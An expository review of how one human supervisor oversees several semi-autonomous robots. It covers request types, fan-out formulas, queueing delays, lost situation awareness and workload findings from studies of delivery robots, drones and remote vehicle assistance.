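# Asking a busy supervisor: attention, response delay and human oversight of several robots

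## What it costs to ask a person who is watching several robots

In multi-robot supervision, one person oversees several robots that do most of their work alone and contact that person when they need a decision. Such robots carry deliveries across university campuses and hospitals and stock warehouse shelves. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes the usual workplace as a single operator watching several robots' camera feeds side by side on a screen. Some companies are only now moving towards this arrangement. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that Coco Robotics, which had relied on remote human drivers, was launching a delivery robot that drives itself.

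A supervisor might be watching six delivery robots on her screen. Robot 2 has stopped at a row of cones that half closes the pavement, and it can't tell from its cameras whether the gap on the left is a footpath or part of a building site. It sends her a picture and a yes-or-no question. At the same moment, robot 5 reaches a fork. The shorter route passes a school gate at closing time, and the longer one avoids the crowd but adds four minutes. Robot 5's instructions don't rank speed against keeping clear of children, so it sends a question too. Each question would take the supervisor about a minute, and she can read only one of them now.

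A supervisor here is the person who oversees the robots and answers their questions without steering them continuously. The robots are semi-autonomous, which means they carry out most of a task themselves but depend on a person for some decisions. A request is any message in which a robot asks the supervisor for a decision, a confirmation, information or a takeover. A preference query is a request whose answer tells the robot what a person wants. Robot 5's message is a preference query, but robot 2's is not, because robot 2 needs a fact about the street. Response time is the time between a robot sending a request and receiving the answer, including any wait before the supervisor begins to answer.

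Oversight is the supervisor's ability to learn what a robot is about to do or has done, judge it, and correct it in time. A supervisor could answer every request within seconds and still oversee her robots poorly if one of them was doing something wrong and never asked her about it.

### Watching all the time, or looking when a robot asks

Zhou and colleagues distinguish continuous monitoring, where the supervisor watches the feeds and steps in when she sees a reason to, from supervision by request, where she looks at a robot only when it asks. Supervision by request is also called "manage by exception" in the robotics literature. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for road vehicles in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, calling remote help reactive if the vehicle requests it and proactive if a monitoring operator notices the need. Aurora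 (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff provide context in response to triggers that a truck sends.

Looking at a robot only when it asks frees a supervisor's attention, and there is some direct evidence that this reduces workload. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking its object detections on the same screen. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules (for instance, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds), and one with alerts from a learned policy. The mean score on a standard workload questionnaire was 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with the fixed rules and 39.5 with the learned policy, significantly lower than with either alternative. Participants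 said that alerts reduced the need for constant watching, especially when they were busy checking objects. The benefit probably grows when there are more feeds to watch, but the experiment used only one robot and did not test this.

Under supervision by request, a robot has to detect its own problem before it can ask for help. In their experiments, Olsen and Goodrich (*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*) noticed that users frequently saw a robot wandering into a dead end and stepped in before the robot had detected anything. A supervisor who waited for the request would have arrived later. This delay matters more when the need is urgent and the vehicle does not see it itself. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described an incident that exposed the limits of remote supervision when vehicles or the public need immediate intervention.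 A fleet that relies on requests alone is therefore supervised about as well as its robots can recognize their own limits.

### What robots ask for, and why they have to

The least demanding request is for a confirmation. *Fleet response* (2024), from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the car may ask a human agent which lane the cones are meant to close. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company that also wrote to Markey, has its agents approve or suggest driving choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

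A robot can also lay out options and let the person choose. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes a scheme in which the vehicle suggests several paths and the operator picks one. Having the operator place waypoints (points along the vehicle's route) by hand instead takes long enough to cause stop-and-go driving. Preference queries also usually offer a choice, with the robot showing two ways of doing the job and the person saying which is better.

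Some questions come without options to choose from because the robot lacks a goal. If an order names only a building with three doors, the supervisor has to state where the parcel should go.

The most demanding request is for a takeover, in which the person controls the robot's movements for a while and then hands control back. Shi and colleagues distinguish driving from assisting by how the vehicle uses the person's input. The person is assisting if the vehicle's software uses the input for sensing or planning and still does the driving, but is driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. An operator could therefore turn a steering wheel to show that she would go round an object and still only be assisting, if the vehicle treats this as information about the object. Aurora and May Mobility both told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles remotely.

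Better programming can't remove the need to ask, partly because people leave things out when they teach a robot. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The person pays little attention to how close the arm comes to a human, so the demonstrations contain almost no usable information about that distance. Merker and colleagues attribute this to limited working memory, because nobody can attend to every aspect of a task at once. Their robot works out which aspects the teaching neglected, then shows two movements that differ in exactly those aspects.

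The surroundings can also lack needed information, as with robot 2's cones. And sometimes a robot understands both the instruction and the scene but cannot do the job. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that separates this case from ambiguity. It generates several candidate actions, predicts their outcomes, and uses an image-and-text model to compare those outcomes with the instruction. If more than one outcome remains plausible, the robot asks a short clarifying question, such as whether the person meant left or right. If the only remaining option is "none of the above", it asks the person to intervene and correct its movements. The distinction saves supervisor time because answering in a sentence is much quicker than giving a demonstration.

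Robot failures cause many of the requests that take a lot of a supervisor's attention. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), robots can detect and resolve some failures alone, but most failures in complex and changing settings still require a person.

### Four costs of one question

The most visible burden on the supervisor is the time she takes to answer, which depends heavily on the form of the question. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) timed online workers as they compared hotels by price, guest rating and travel times. Converted from money back into seconds, its fitted costs come to roughly 5 seconds per hotel for a complete ranking. Ranking only the top few took a little over half a minute, almost regardless of how many places workers had to fill. A robot supervisor probably needs longer,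 because the experiment minimized the time for understanding the instructions, while a supervisor has to find out which robot is asking and what surrounds it before she can decide. Olsen and Goodrich similarly argue that most of the effort of dealing with a robot is thinking rather than handling input devices.

An answer can also oblige the supervisor to keep watching. Suppose she tells a vehicle that it may drive through an area where its sensors had detected an object. The vehicle may then ignore that object, and its collision avoidance no longer protects it reliably there. Shi and colleagues therefore hold that the supervisor must monitor the vehicle until it is back within the conditions it was designed for. Even if she can answer with a single click, she has to keep watching for the whole manoeuvre.

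Interruption is a separate cost, and the hardest one to express in minutes. It covers the disturbed work and annoyance that a request causes, apart from the time taken to answer it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents rather than robots, and their model counts the cost of notifying the person separately from the cost of the person's answer. An agent that finds the answer by itself can withdraw its question and save the answering cost, but not the notification cost, because the notification has already been sent. Repetition plausibly makes the interruption worse. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) allows the cost of a question to depend on how many similar ones the person has already seen, and Jiang and colleagues warn that excessive or badly timed requests can lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop taking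 alerts seriously.

The asking robot also loses time, though not necessarily as much as the response takes. A Waymo car keeps using the information it has while it waits, and the situation may clear up before anyone answers. Aurora's trucks must stay safe if no answer comes, for example by pulling off the freeway, but a parked truck is still late. Robot 2, in front of its cones, has nothing else to do, so it loses the whole response time. Research on preference queries has often left out this lost time. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) lists the assumption that people can answer at once among its limitations, and the simulated users of Jiang and colleagues also responded immediately. Assuming instant answers makes asking look better than it is, because the robot loses no time waiting.

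A study of a single robot cannot show how asking the supervisor a question delays other robots. Wang and colleagues give an example with two coding agents that work for the same person. Both have paused, one to ask which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other to ask whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. To measure how much the agents interfere with each other, Wang and colleagues take the cost of the two tasks when they share one person and subtract the cost of each task when it has that person to itself.

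The same subtraction works for robots 2 and 5. With a supervisor each, both robots would lose one minute, so two minutes in total. With one supervisor, the robot she serves first loses one minute and the other loses two, because it waits through its neighbour's answer before its own begins. The total is three minutes, and the extra minute is the delay that sharing creates. In general, if *n* robots ask at the same moment and each answer takes *s* minutes, the robots together lose

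*s* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 minutes,

of which *s* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comes from sharing. For four robots and one-minute answers that is ten minutes, six of them due to sharing.

A robot cannot tell from its own situation how much its question will delay the other robots. The same question has no effect on them when none of them needs help, but it can delay them when three more are about to ask. Robots can also be delayed without waiting in a queue. *FlyKites* (2025) deals with robots that explore areas with poor radio contact, where a robot can receive help only while a chain of neighbouring robots links it to the operator. The robots in that chain have to stay in range until the help is complete, even though none of them asked for it.

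### An illustration with round numbers

In a hypothetical fleet, each delivery robot works for 9 minutes on average between requests, and each request takes 1 minute of the supervisor's time. The 9 minutes are the robot's neglect time, or how long it works acceptably without attention. The 1 minute is the interaction time, or how long the supervisor must attend to the robot before she can leave it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich use these two quantities to derive fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

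A robot with a supervisor to itself would go through a ten-minute cycle. It would send six requests an hour, stand still for six minutes of that hour and work for the other 54. With more robots the result depends on further assumptions:

- The robots are alike, and each one's requests come independently of the others'.
- A robot does no useful work from the moment it asks until it has its answer.
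- The supervisor has no other duties, serves one request at a time and finishes it before she turns to the next.
- The minute covers everything she does for a request, from noticing it to sending the answer. The interruption costs nothing beyond that.
- Her answers are correct.

The 9 minutes are an average, and real intervals vary, so two robots will sometimes ask at the same time even when the supervisor is idle for most of the hour. If every robot worked for exactly 9 minutes and every answer took exactly 1 minute, a dispatcher could stagger a small fleet so that no two requests overlapped.

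Some of the assumptions make the supervisor's job look harder than it is, since many robots can do something useful while they wait. Others make it look easier. Requests are not independent when one event causes robots across the fleet to ask for help. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, according to a Waymo statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. The interval of 9 minutes is also optimistic for difficult ground. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the exploring robot raised 17 alerts in an average ten-minute session under the fixed rules, about one every 35 seconds, and still raised nearly 11 under the learned policy.

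## How many robots one person can attend to

While one of the delivery robots works alone for 9 minutes, its supervisor has time to answer nine one-minute requests from other robots. She can therefore look after ten, those nine and the one that is working. Olsen and Goodrich turned this reasoning into a formula in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (9 + 1) / 1 = 10.

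Fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. That share is the interaction time divided by the sum of the interaction time and the neglect time. In the example the share is one tenth, so the fan-out is ten. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the result as an upper bound and derive it only for robots that are alike and independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's.

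For a mixed team, they replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to interact with all the others. A team of eight delivery robots and one cleaning robot that tolerates only 5 minutes of neglect would fail, because interacting with the eight delivery robots takes 8 minutes.

### What the two times depend on

Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time using a curve that shows how a robot's current effectiveness, for instance its speed towards the goal, falls after a person stops attending to it. The designer sets the minimum acceptable effectiveness, and the neglect time is how long the curve stays above that minimum. On any one trip, a delivery robot drives normally until it meets something it can't handle and then stops. But the stops come at different times on different trips, so the average over many trips falls gradually.

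Crandall and colleagues point out that choosing a stricter acceptable minimum raises the robot's average performance but shortens its neglect time. The same robot then has a smaller fan-out. Neglect time is also shorter among many obstacles, because the robot gets stuck sooner. A designer can lengthen neglect time without making the robot more useful. For example, a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done.

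Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to serve, understanding that robot's situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. Understanding also takes longer, because the supervisor has to rebuild her picture of a robot she had stopped thinking about. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that this rebuilding limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become.

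If interaction time grows with the fleet, the formula's result depends on the number of robots, which is the quantity it is meant to predict. Suppose that in the example each robot after the first adds 3 seconds to every interaction, because the supervisor has one more feed to scan. The fan-out then falls from 10 to just under 8.

Increasing a robot's neglect time can also make interactions longer. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions written in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person ends up with less free time than before.

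### How Olsen and Wood measured it

A year later, *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divided activity time by interaction time instead. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not the person is watching it. It equals the neglect time plus whatever part of the interaction time the robot spends moving. A car moves during nearly all the time its driver attends to it, so the two formulas agree for a car. A delivery robot that stands still until it has its answer is active only for the 9 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 9. This is compatible with the earlier result of ten, because the supervisor has ten robots in her care and nine are moving while she serves the other one. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, still cites the activity-time version as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control.

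One way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the team's results stop improving. This is slow, because each fleet size needs many trials and a realistic task lasts from 20 minutes to several hours. Olsen and Wood therefore gave people more robots than they could use and counted, at regular intervals, how many were active.

Their participants searched simulated mazes for ten targets with 18 robots, directing each robot by dragging its goal across the screen. The "simple" robots drove straight ahead and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robots deflected off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends, and the "plan" robots worked out a path around everything within their sensor range. Some early participants took their payment without trying hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to races of eight people at a time with cash prizes. The average number of active robots was:

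| Robot type | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

All three types had the same interface, so if the formula is right, activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for each. In the first race it was 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference.

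That confirmation is weaker than it may seem, because Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time from the formula itself. They couldn't observe it, since it passes mostly in the user's head. The only test was whether the calculated time stayed constant across robot types, and it didn't always. On the low-resolution display, the simple robots needed more interaction time than the other two types. When Olsen and Wood made the bounce robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the calculated interaction time fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They took the drop in interaction time as a sign that monitoring and switching take less time when there are fewer robots to keep going. The simulated robots also never crashed, so users probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

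### When requests collide

The formula assumes that each robot needs help exactly when the supervisor has finished with the previous one. Real requests come at irregular times, and a queue calculation shows how long robots wait as a result.

The calculation uses the delivery fleet and its assumptions, except that the 1 minute for an answer is now an average, like the 9 minutes between requests. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so a robot is as likely to ask in the next minute whether it has been working for one minute or twenty. Robots that ask while the supervisor is busy wait in a single queue.

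With exponential times, a robot that sends a request finds, on average, as many robots ahead of it as would be stopped if it did not belong to the fleet at all. Each of those takes a minute, and then its own answer takes a minute. If *R*(*n*) is the average response time with *n* robots and *L*(*n*) is the average number of robots that are stopped, waiting or being served, then

*R*(*n*) = 1 + *L*(*n* − 1) and *L*(*n*) = *n* × *R*(*n*) / (9 + *R*(*n*)).

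The second equation says that a robot is stopped for *R* minutes out of every cycle of 9 + *R*. Starting from an empty fleet, with *L*(0) = 0, the two equations build up the answer one robot at a time. A single robot waits 1 minute and is stopped a tenth of the time. With two robots the response time is 1.1 minutes and 0.22 robots are stopped, so with three it is 1.22 minutes, and so on:

| Robots | Average response time (minutes) | Robots working, on average | Supervisor's utilisation |
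|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 48% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 98% |
| 20 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 99.9% |

Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's time that she spends serving requests. At the fan-out of ten, a robot waits 2 minutes before she starts on its request, and on average two and a half robots are standing still, even though she is idle 17% of the time. She can't save that idle time for later, and she can't work any faster when several requests arrive at once.

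In this example, no fleet can keep more than nine robots working, because the supervisor completes at most one request a minute and each completed request lets a robot work for 9 minutes. Increasing the fleet from five robots to ten adds 3.2 working robots. Going from ten to fifteen adds 1.3, and going from fifteen to twenty adds less than 0.2.

Delay climbs as utilisation nears 100% because a queue shrinks only when the supervisor serves requests faster than new ones arrive. The less slack she has, the longer each chance pile-up lasts and the more likely another is to start before she has cleared it. Delay rises most sharply in a very large fleet, where stopped robots hardly reduce the flow of new requests. There the average response time is the answering time divided by the share of time she is idle, which gives 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Delay rises less sharply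 in a small fleet because a robot that is already waiting sends no further requests. In the example, each additional robot beyond about fifteen adds about a minute to every robot's response time.

A supervisor may also start to struggle well before she is fully busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, utilisation passes 70% with the eighth robot.

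These averages hold only if requests are independent, and an event like the San Francisco blackout would make the queue far longer. Requests at more regular intervals and answers of equal length would shorten it.

### Waits that the supervisor does not notice

In the queue calculation, a robot that needs help joins the queue at once and the supervisor always knows that it is there. Cummings and Mitchell did not assume this. They studied uncrewed aircraft, and they break down the time that a vehicle loses to its human supervisor as follows:

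- **Interaction wait:** the supervisor is attending to the vehicle, but still has to work out the problem, find a solution and send it.
- **Queue wait:** the supervisor is busy with another vehicle.
- **Wait through loss of situation awareness:** the vehicle needs attention and the supervisor has not realized it. Situation awareness is her current understanding of what a vehicle is doing and what surrounds it.

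The third wait can occur when she is overloaded, but also when she has so little to do that her attention drifts. Cummings and Mitchell put the waits into the fan-out formula. They print it as

WT = Σ WTQ + Σ WTSA

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

where FO is fan-out, NT neglect time, IT interaction time and WT waiting time. WTQ is a wait in the queue and WTSA a wait through lost situation awareness, each summed over all its occurrences. IT(WTI) is not a product. It means that the interaction wait, WTI, is already part of the interaction time. With no waiting the formula reduces to the original one.

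To measure the waits, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were officers or officer trainees, and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves. The participants watched them, changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most conditions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

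Three participants used each of the four versions of the planning display. The "manual" version listed the schedule as a table of text, and the "passive" version drew it as a timeline. The "active" version also marked periods when several aircraft would need the person at the same time and recommended changes to the schedule. In the "superactive" version, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell call this management by exception. They use the term more strictly than it is used in supervision by request, because here the aircraft acts if the person does nothing.

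Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds and queue waits 35.0 seconds. Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 263.7 seconds and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, a participant forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, or let one fly into a danger area without redirecting it.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The fall was 36% even in the superactive version, which took over the routine commands and should have left few queues. More help from the display didn't always reduce waiting. People with the active version spent their free moments trying to perfect the schedule, which the computer kept suggesting improvements to. They lost track of the aircraft, and long queues built up late in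 the session.

Three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell say the small sample limits how far the results generalize. They measured lost awareness indirectly, as the time when an aircraft had a problem and the participant was not engaged in any task. This measure could not distinguish someone who had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it from someone who had missed it. They also could not separate out the time a person needs to reorient after switching between aircraft.

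The corrected formula also treats the two added waits alike, although they affect capacity differently. While one robot waits in a queue, the supervisor is serving another, and the formula already counts that service as interaction time. Adding the queue wait counts that time twice and makes the estimate very cautious. With ten delivery robots and a 2-minute queue wait, the formula gives a capacity of 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4 robots. But only about 3.5 robots would be working in a team of four, compared with 7.5 in a team of ten. By contrast, when the supervisor hasn't noticed that any robot needs help, no robot is being served, so the waiting time is lost. Most of the added waiting in the experiment was of this kind, so double counting probably accounts for only a small part of the fall in the estimate.

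### Spare capacity

Both the queue and the unnoticed waits suggest giving a supervisor fewer robots than the maximum. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) examined what people do with the attention this frees. Sixteen of the 48 participants worked alone and 32 in pairs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs searched buildings for bombs with six simulated robots. The rest did the same and also looked for mines outdoors with eight mine-sweeping robots. Partners saw the same map and could write to each other, but nobody assigned them roles. Meanwhile, a simulated commander sent everyone questions to answer.

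In the bombs-only task, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, compared with 2.19 per person in pairs. They also found more bombs, averaging 5 against 3.56 per person in pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the task with mines, people in pairs answered 42% more of the commander's questions than people working alone and reported 27% less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues concluded that a lower fan-out need not mean worse performance and that people in pairs had spare capacity.

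The mine counts make this less clear-cut. People working alone found 28 mines on average and people in pairs found 15.25 each, so a pair found only slightly more than one person. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task, because most mines lay near the building entrances and the rest were harder to find and mattered less. That is plausible, but the second person's spare attention still added few mines to the total. The pairs that did best divided the labour. The more unevenly two partners shared the mine-sweepers, the more mines they found together (a correlation of 0.89).

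They then used a simulation to find out what spare attention could achieve in a task that could benefit from it. Its robots needed attention for a tenth of the time, as the delivery robots do, so the fan-out was again ten. A robot's performance rose steadily while the simulated supervisor attended to it and declined steadily afterwards. A supervisor with free time could return to a robot before its performance fell to the minimum. Total performance was highest with about five robots, which left half of the supervisor's capacity free. Two supervisors with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating.

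Whetten and colleagues say that the 50% figure comes from their model's assumptions, and the model leaves out errors and the effects of switching between robots. In the simulation, performance declined from the moment the supervisor looked away, so an early visit always helped. A delivery robot that drives normally until it stops would not benefit from an early visit unless the supervisor saw trouble ahead. For such robots, spare capacity mainly shortens queues. With five robots, the supervisor is free for about half her time and a robot waits 0.5 minutes before she begins on its request, compared with 2 minutes with ten.

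### How long the supervisor believes she can look away

The simulation by Whetten and colleagues also assumed that a supervisor with no spare time returns to each robot exactly when its performance reaches the minimum. Olsen and Wood had already seen that people don't do this. They first measured neglect time without users, by placing robots at random, giving them a goal and timing how long they made progress. Real users left the robots alone for much less time. They stepped in early at dead ends, as Olsen and Goodrich had also noticed, and set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots to reach distant ones. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time during real use, which fits behaviour better but mixes the robot's ability with the user's trust.

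*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below that bound as the gap between the estimate and the ability widens. In the paper's validation study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model came closer to what people achieved.

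If the supervisor of the delivery robots believes that each one can manage only 4 minutes alone, and she spends a minute on each check, she has time for five robots when she could handle ten. If she overestimates and checks only every 15 minutes, a robot that can't call for help stands still for 6 of those minutes. When she underestimates, making the robots more capable doesn't help until she learns to rely on the improvement.

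A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), also found the new model more accurate, in a different test setting with several sources of uncertainty. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports the same result across three experiments and extends the model to supervisors who command robots in groups. Group commands make large teams possible, but the supervisor sees less of each robot and has less control over it. This evidence comes from the group that designed the model, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

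### Using a capacity number

Fan-out is most useful for ruling out plans and comparing designs. A company that wants one supervisor for thirty of the delivery robots can see at once that most of them would stand still. In Olsen and Wood's races, the low-resolution display raised the calculated interaction effort by 25% to 46%, an increase that a designer could easily have missed without the calculation.

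Fan-out doesn't measure how long robots wait. Doubling the delivery robots' neglect time to 18 minutes and halving their interaction time to 30 seconds both raise the fan-out from 10 to 19. In a fleet of ten, the queue calculation also gives about 9.1 working robots for both changes. But the average response time is 1.7 minutes with the longer neglect time and 0.9 minutes with the shorter interactions. For a robot blocking a pavement, that difference may matter more than the fan-out.

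Recent estimates also describe average load rather than waiting time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how long a single robot ran and how long a person had to intervene in four manipulation tasks. From those times, it estimates that ten robots would occupy one person for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. Dividing the running times by the intervention times gives a fan-out of more than 30 for the most demanding task and more than 100 for the least demanding. *Reverse to Advance* does not claim that one person could supervise that many robots. It warns that the averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and it did not test several robots together.

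The number of robots one person can attend to in one setting does not carry over to another. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) considers a universal limit impractical to define, because the limit varies widely with the task, the way people give commands and the robots' behaviour. The task alone can make a large difference. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, the fan-out of the same planning robots rose from 5.11 to 9.09 when the share of obstacles fell from 35% to 22%. Robots that have to coordinate with one another may not fit the fan-out formula. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, if the person manages the coordination, the effort grows faster than the number of robots.

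*GURU* (2026) describes field studies from a programme of the US military research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, so the studies don't show that one person can keep supervising a team that large.

A designer can make the number more useful by stating a response time with it. If the delivery robots may wait no more than 2 minutes on average for an answer, the supervisor in the example can handle seven of them, although their fan-out is ten.

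## What happens between a robot's question and the answer

In the delivery fleet, the supervisor spends one minute on each request. Suppose robot 2 sends its picture of the cones while she is comparing two routes for robot 5. She has to notice the message, stop comparing, find out where robot 2 is and what surrounds it, decide whether the gap is a footpath, and click the answer. Then she has to find her place in robot 5's routes again. The experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar sequence for remotely assisting road vehicles. The operator checks and confirms a notification, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation before acting, then watches the vehicle until the connection ends.

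Some of these steps delay the robot, and others take up the supervisor's time. While a message goes unnoticed, robot 2 stands still but the supervisor gets on with other work. When she goes back to robot 5's routes, robot 2 has already driven off, but she isn't yet free for other requests.

In the queue calculation, which left out the supervisor's return to her earlier task, the average response time with ten robots was 3.0 minutes. If every message went unseen for an extra 20 seconds while she did other things, the response time would rise to about 3.2 minutes. If she instead needed 20 seconds after every answer to pick up her earlier task, it would rise to about 5.2 minutes, because each robot in the queue would also wait through those 20 seconds for every robot ahead of it. She can avoid the return by going straight to the next request, but then the earlier task stays unfinished.

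### Noticing the message

A message competes for attention with whatever the supervisor is already looking at. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works. Operators with one request looked only at the main display, while those with more divided their gaze between the displays in much the same way regardless of the number. Operators neglected requests longest when they had four, and the differences between operators were also largest at that number.

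A single lapse can last several minutes. In an experiment with 12 people and four simulated aircraft, one participant left an aircraft circling for nearly five minutes before realizing that it had stopped following its plan. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account of this experiment, which Cummings and Mitchell later used for their fan-out formula. The average waits from the experiment are totals for a half-hour session, not single delays.

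A sound alert doesn't guarantee the right response. Participants got a red message and a sound when headquarters removed a target from the mission, but they still destroyed eight such targets, out of nominally 60 opportunities.

### Switching to another robot's problem

A person can work on only one complex problem at a time. If the supervisor breaks off her comparison for robot 5, she has to remember how far she got or work it out again later. Breaking off between two decisions should therefore be less disruptive than breaking off in the middle of one. It is harder to say how long the switch takes. Mitchell and colleagues did not time it separately, so their interaction times include it, and they recommended studying it on its own.

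Their participants also held on to tasks for too long. They could ask headquarters to postpone a target's deadline, and they often kept asking until they succeeded, while other aircraft needed them. One session included 41 of these requests.

After switching, the supervisor has to rebuild her situation awareness. Researchers commonly divide this into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For robot 2, she has to see the cones, work out what they close off, and judge whether the gap will still be clear when the robot reaches it.

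The aircraft experiment gives a rough measure of how long people take to notice and answer a question. Participants received 12 questions per session in a chat window, such as how many targets had deadlines in the next five minutes. They took about 37 seconds on average to reply, with session averages ranging from 21 to 59 seconds. No answer needed more than four keystrokes, so typing took little of that time. The questions were the participants' lowest-priority task, so the average also includes time when they had seen a question but were busy with an aircraft.

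Good situation awareness may speed up some steps more than others. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and began to react sooner when their car asked them to take over. But once the analysis included a second measure of the driver's state, awareness explained little of how long the takeover itself took. A remote supervisor starts with less information than a driver sitting in the car, so awareness could matter more for her.

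### Deciding and entering the answer

How long a supervisor takes to decide and reply depends mostly on what the robot needs. In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009), people supervised simulated uncrewed vehicles. Finding an object in a vehicle's camera image took about 25 seconds, because they had to pan and zoom until they saw it. Redirecting a vehicle on the map took about 3 seconds. Both tasks ended with a click or two, so nearly all the difference came from searching.

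A takeover lasts much longer. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite an earlier study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. They doubt that an operator could do this and keep monitoring other vehicles. If the supervisor of ten delivery robots drove one of them for 161 seconds, on average two of the other nine would stop and ask for help before she finished, even if all nine were working when she started.

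### Slower attention at high utilisation

The supervisor also takes longer to turn to a new problem when she is busy. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which this delay was longer at high utilisation. Nehme's thesis appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Each participant supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes through a web page. The vehicles travelled to their search sites by themselves. Participants searched the camera pictures for objects and redirected vehicles around threat areas, which could appear at any time. One group had five identical aircraft. The second had three of these aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles, and the third had a mix of three vehicle types. The group with identical aircraft had the most to do.

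Nehme measured the delay from when a new threat area cut across a vehicle's path to when the participant responded. Avoiding threats was the most important task, so he took a late response to mean that the participant hadn't noticed the threat, rather than that she had put off responding. For each quarter of the session, he then compared the delays with utilisation, the share of time that a participant spent operating the display. Time spent only watching didn't count as busy.

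In all three groups, participants responded more slowly at 80–90% utilisation than at 60–70%. In the second and third groups, they were also slower at 80–90% than at any level between 40% and 60%. For the first group, the overall effect of utilisation was not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

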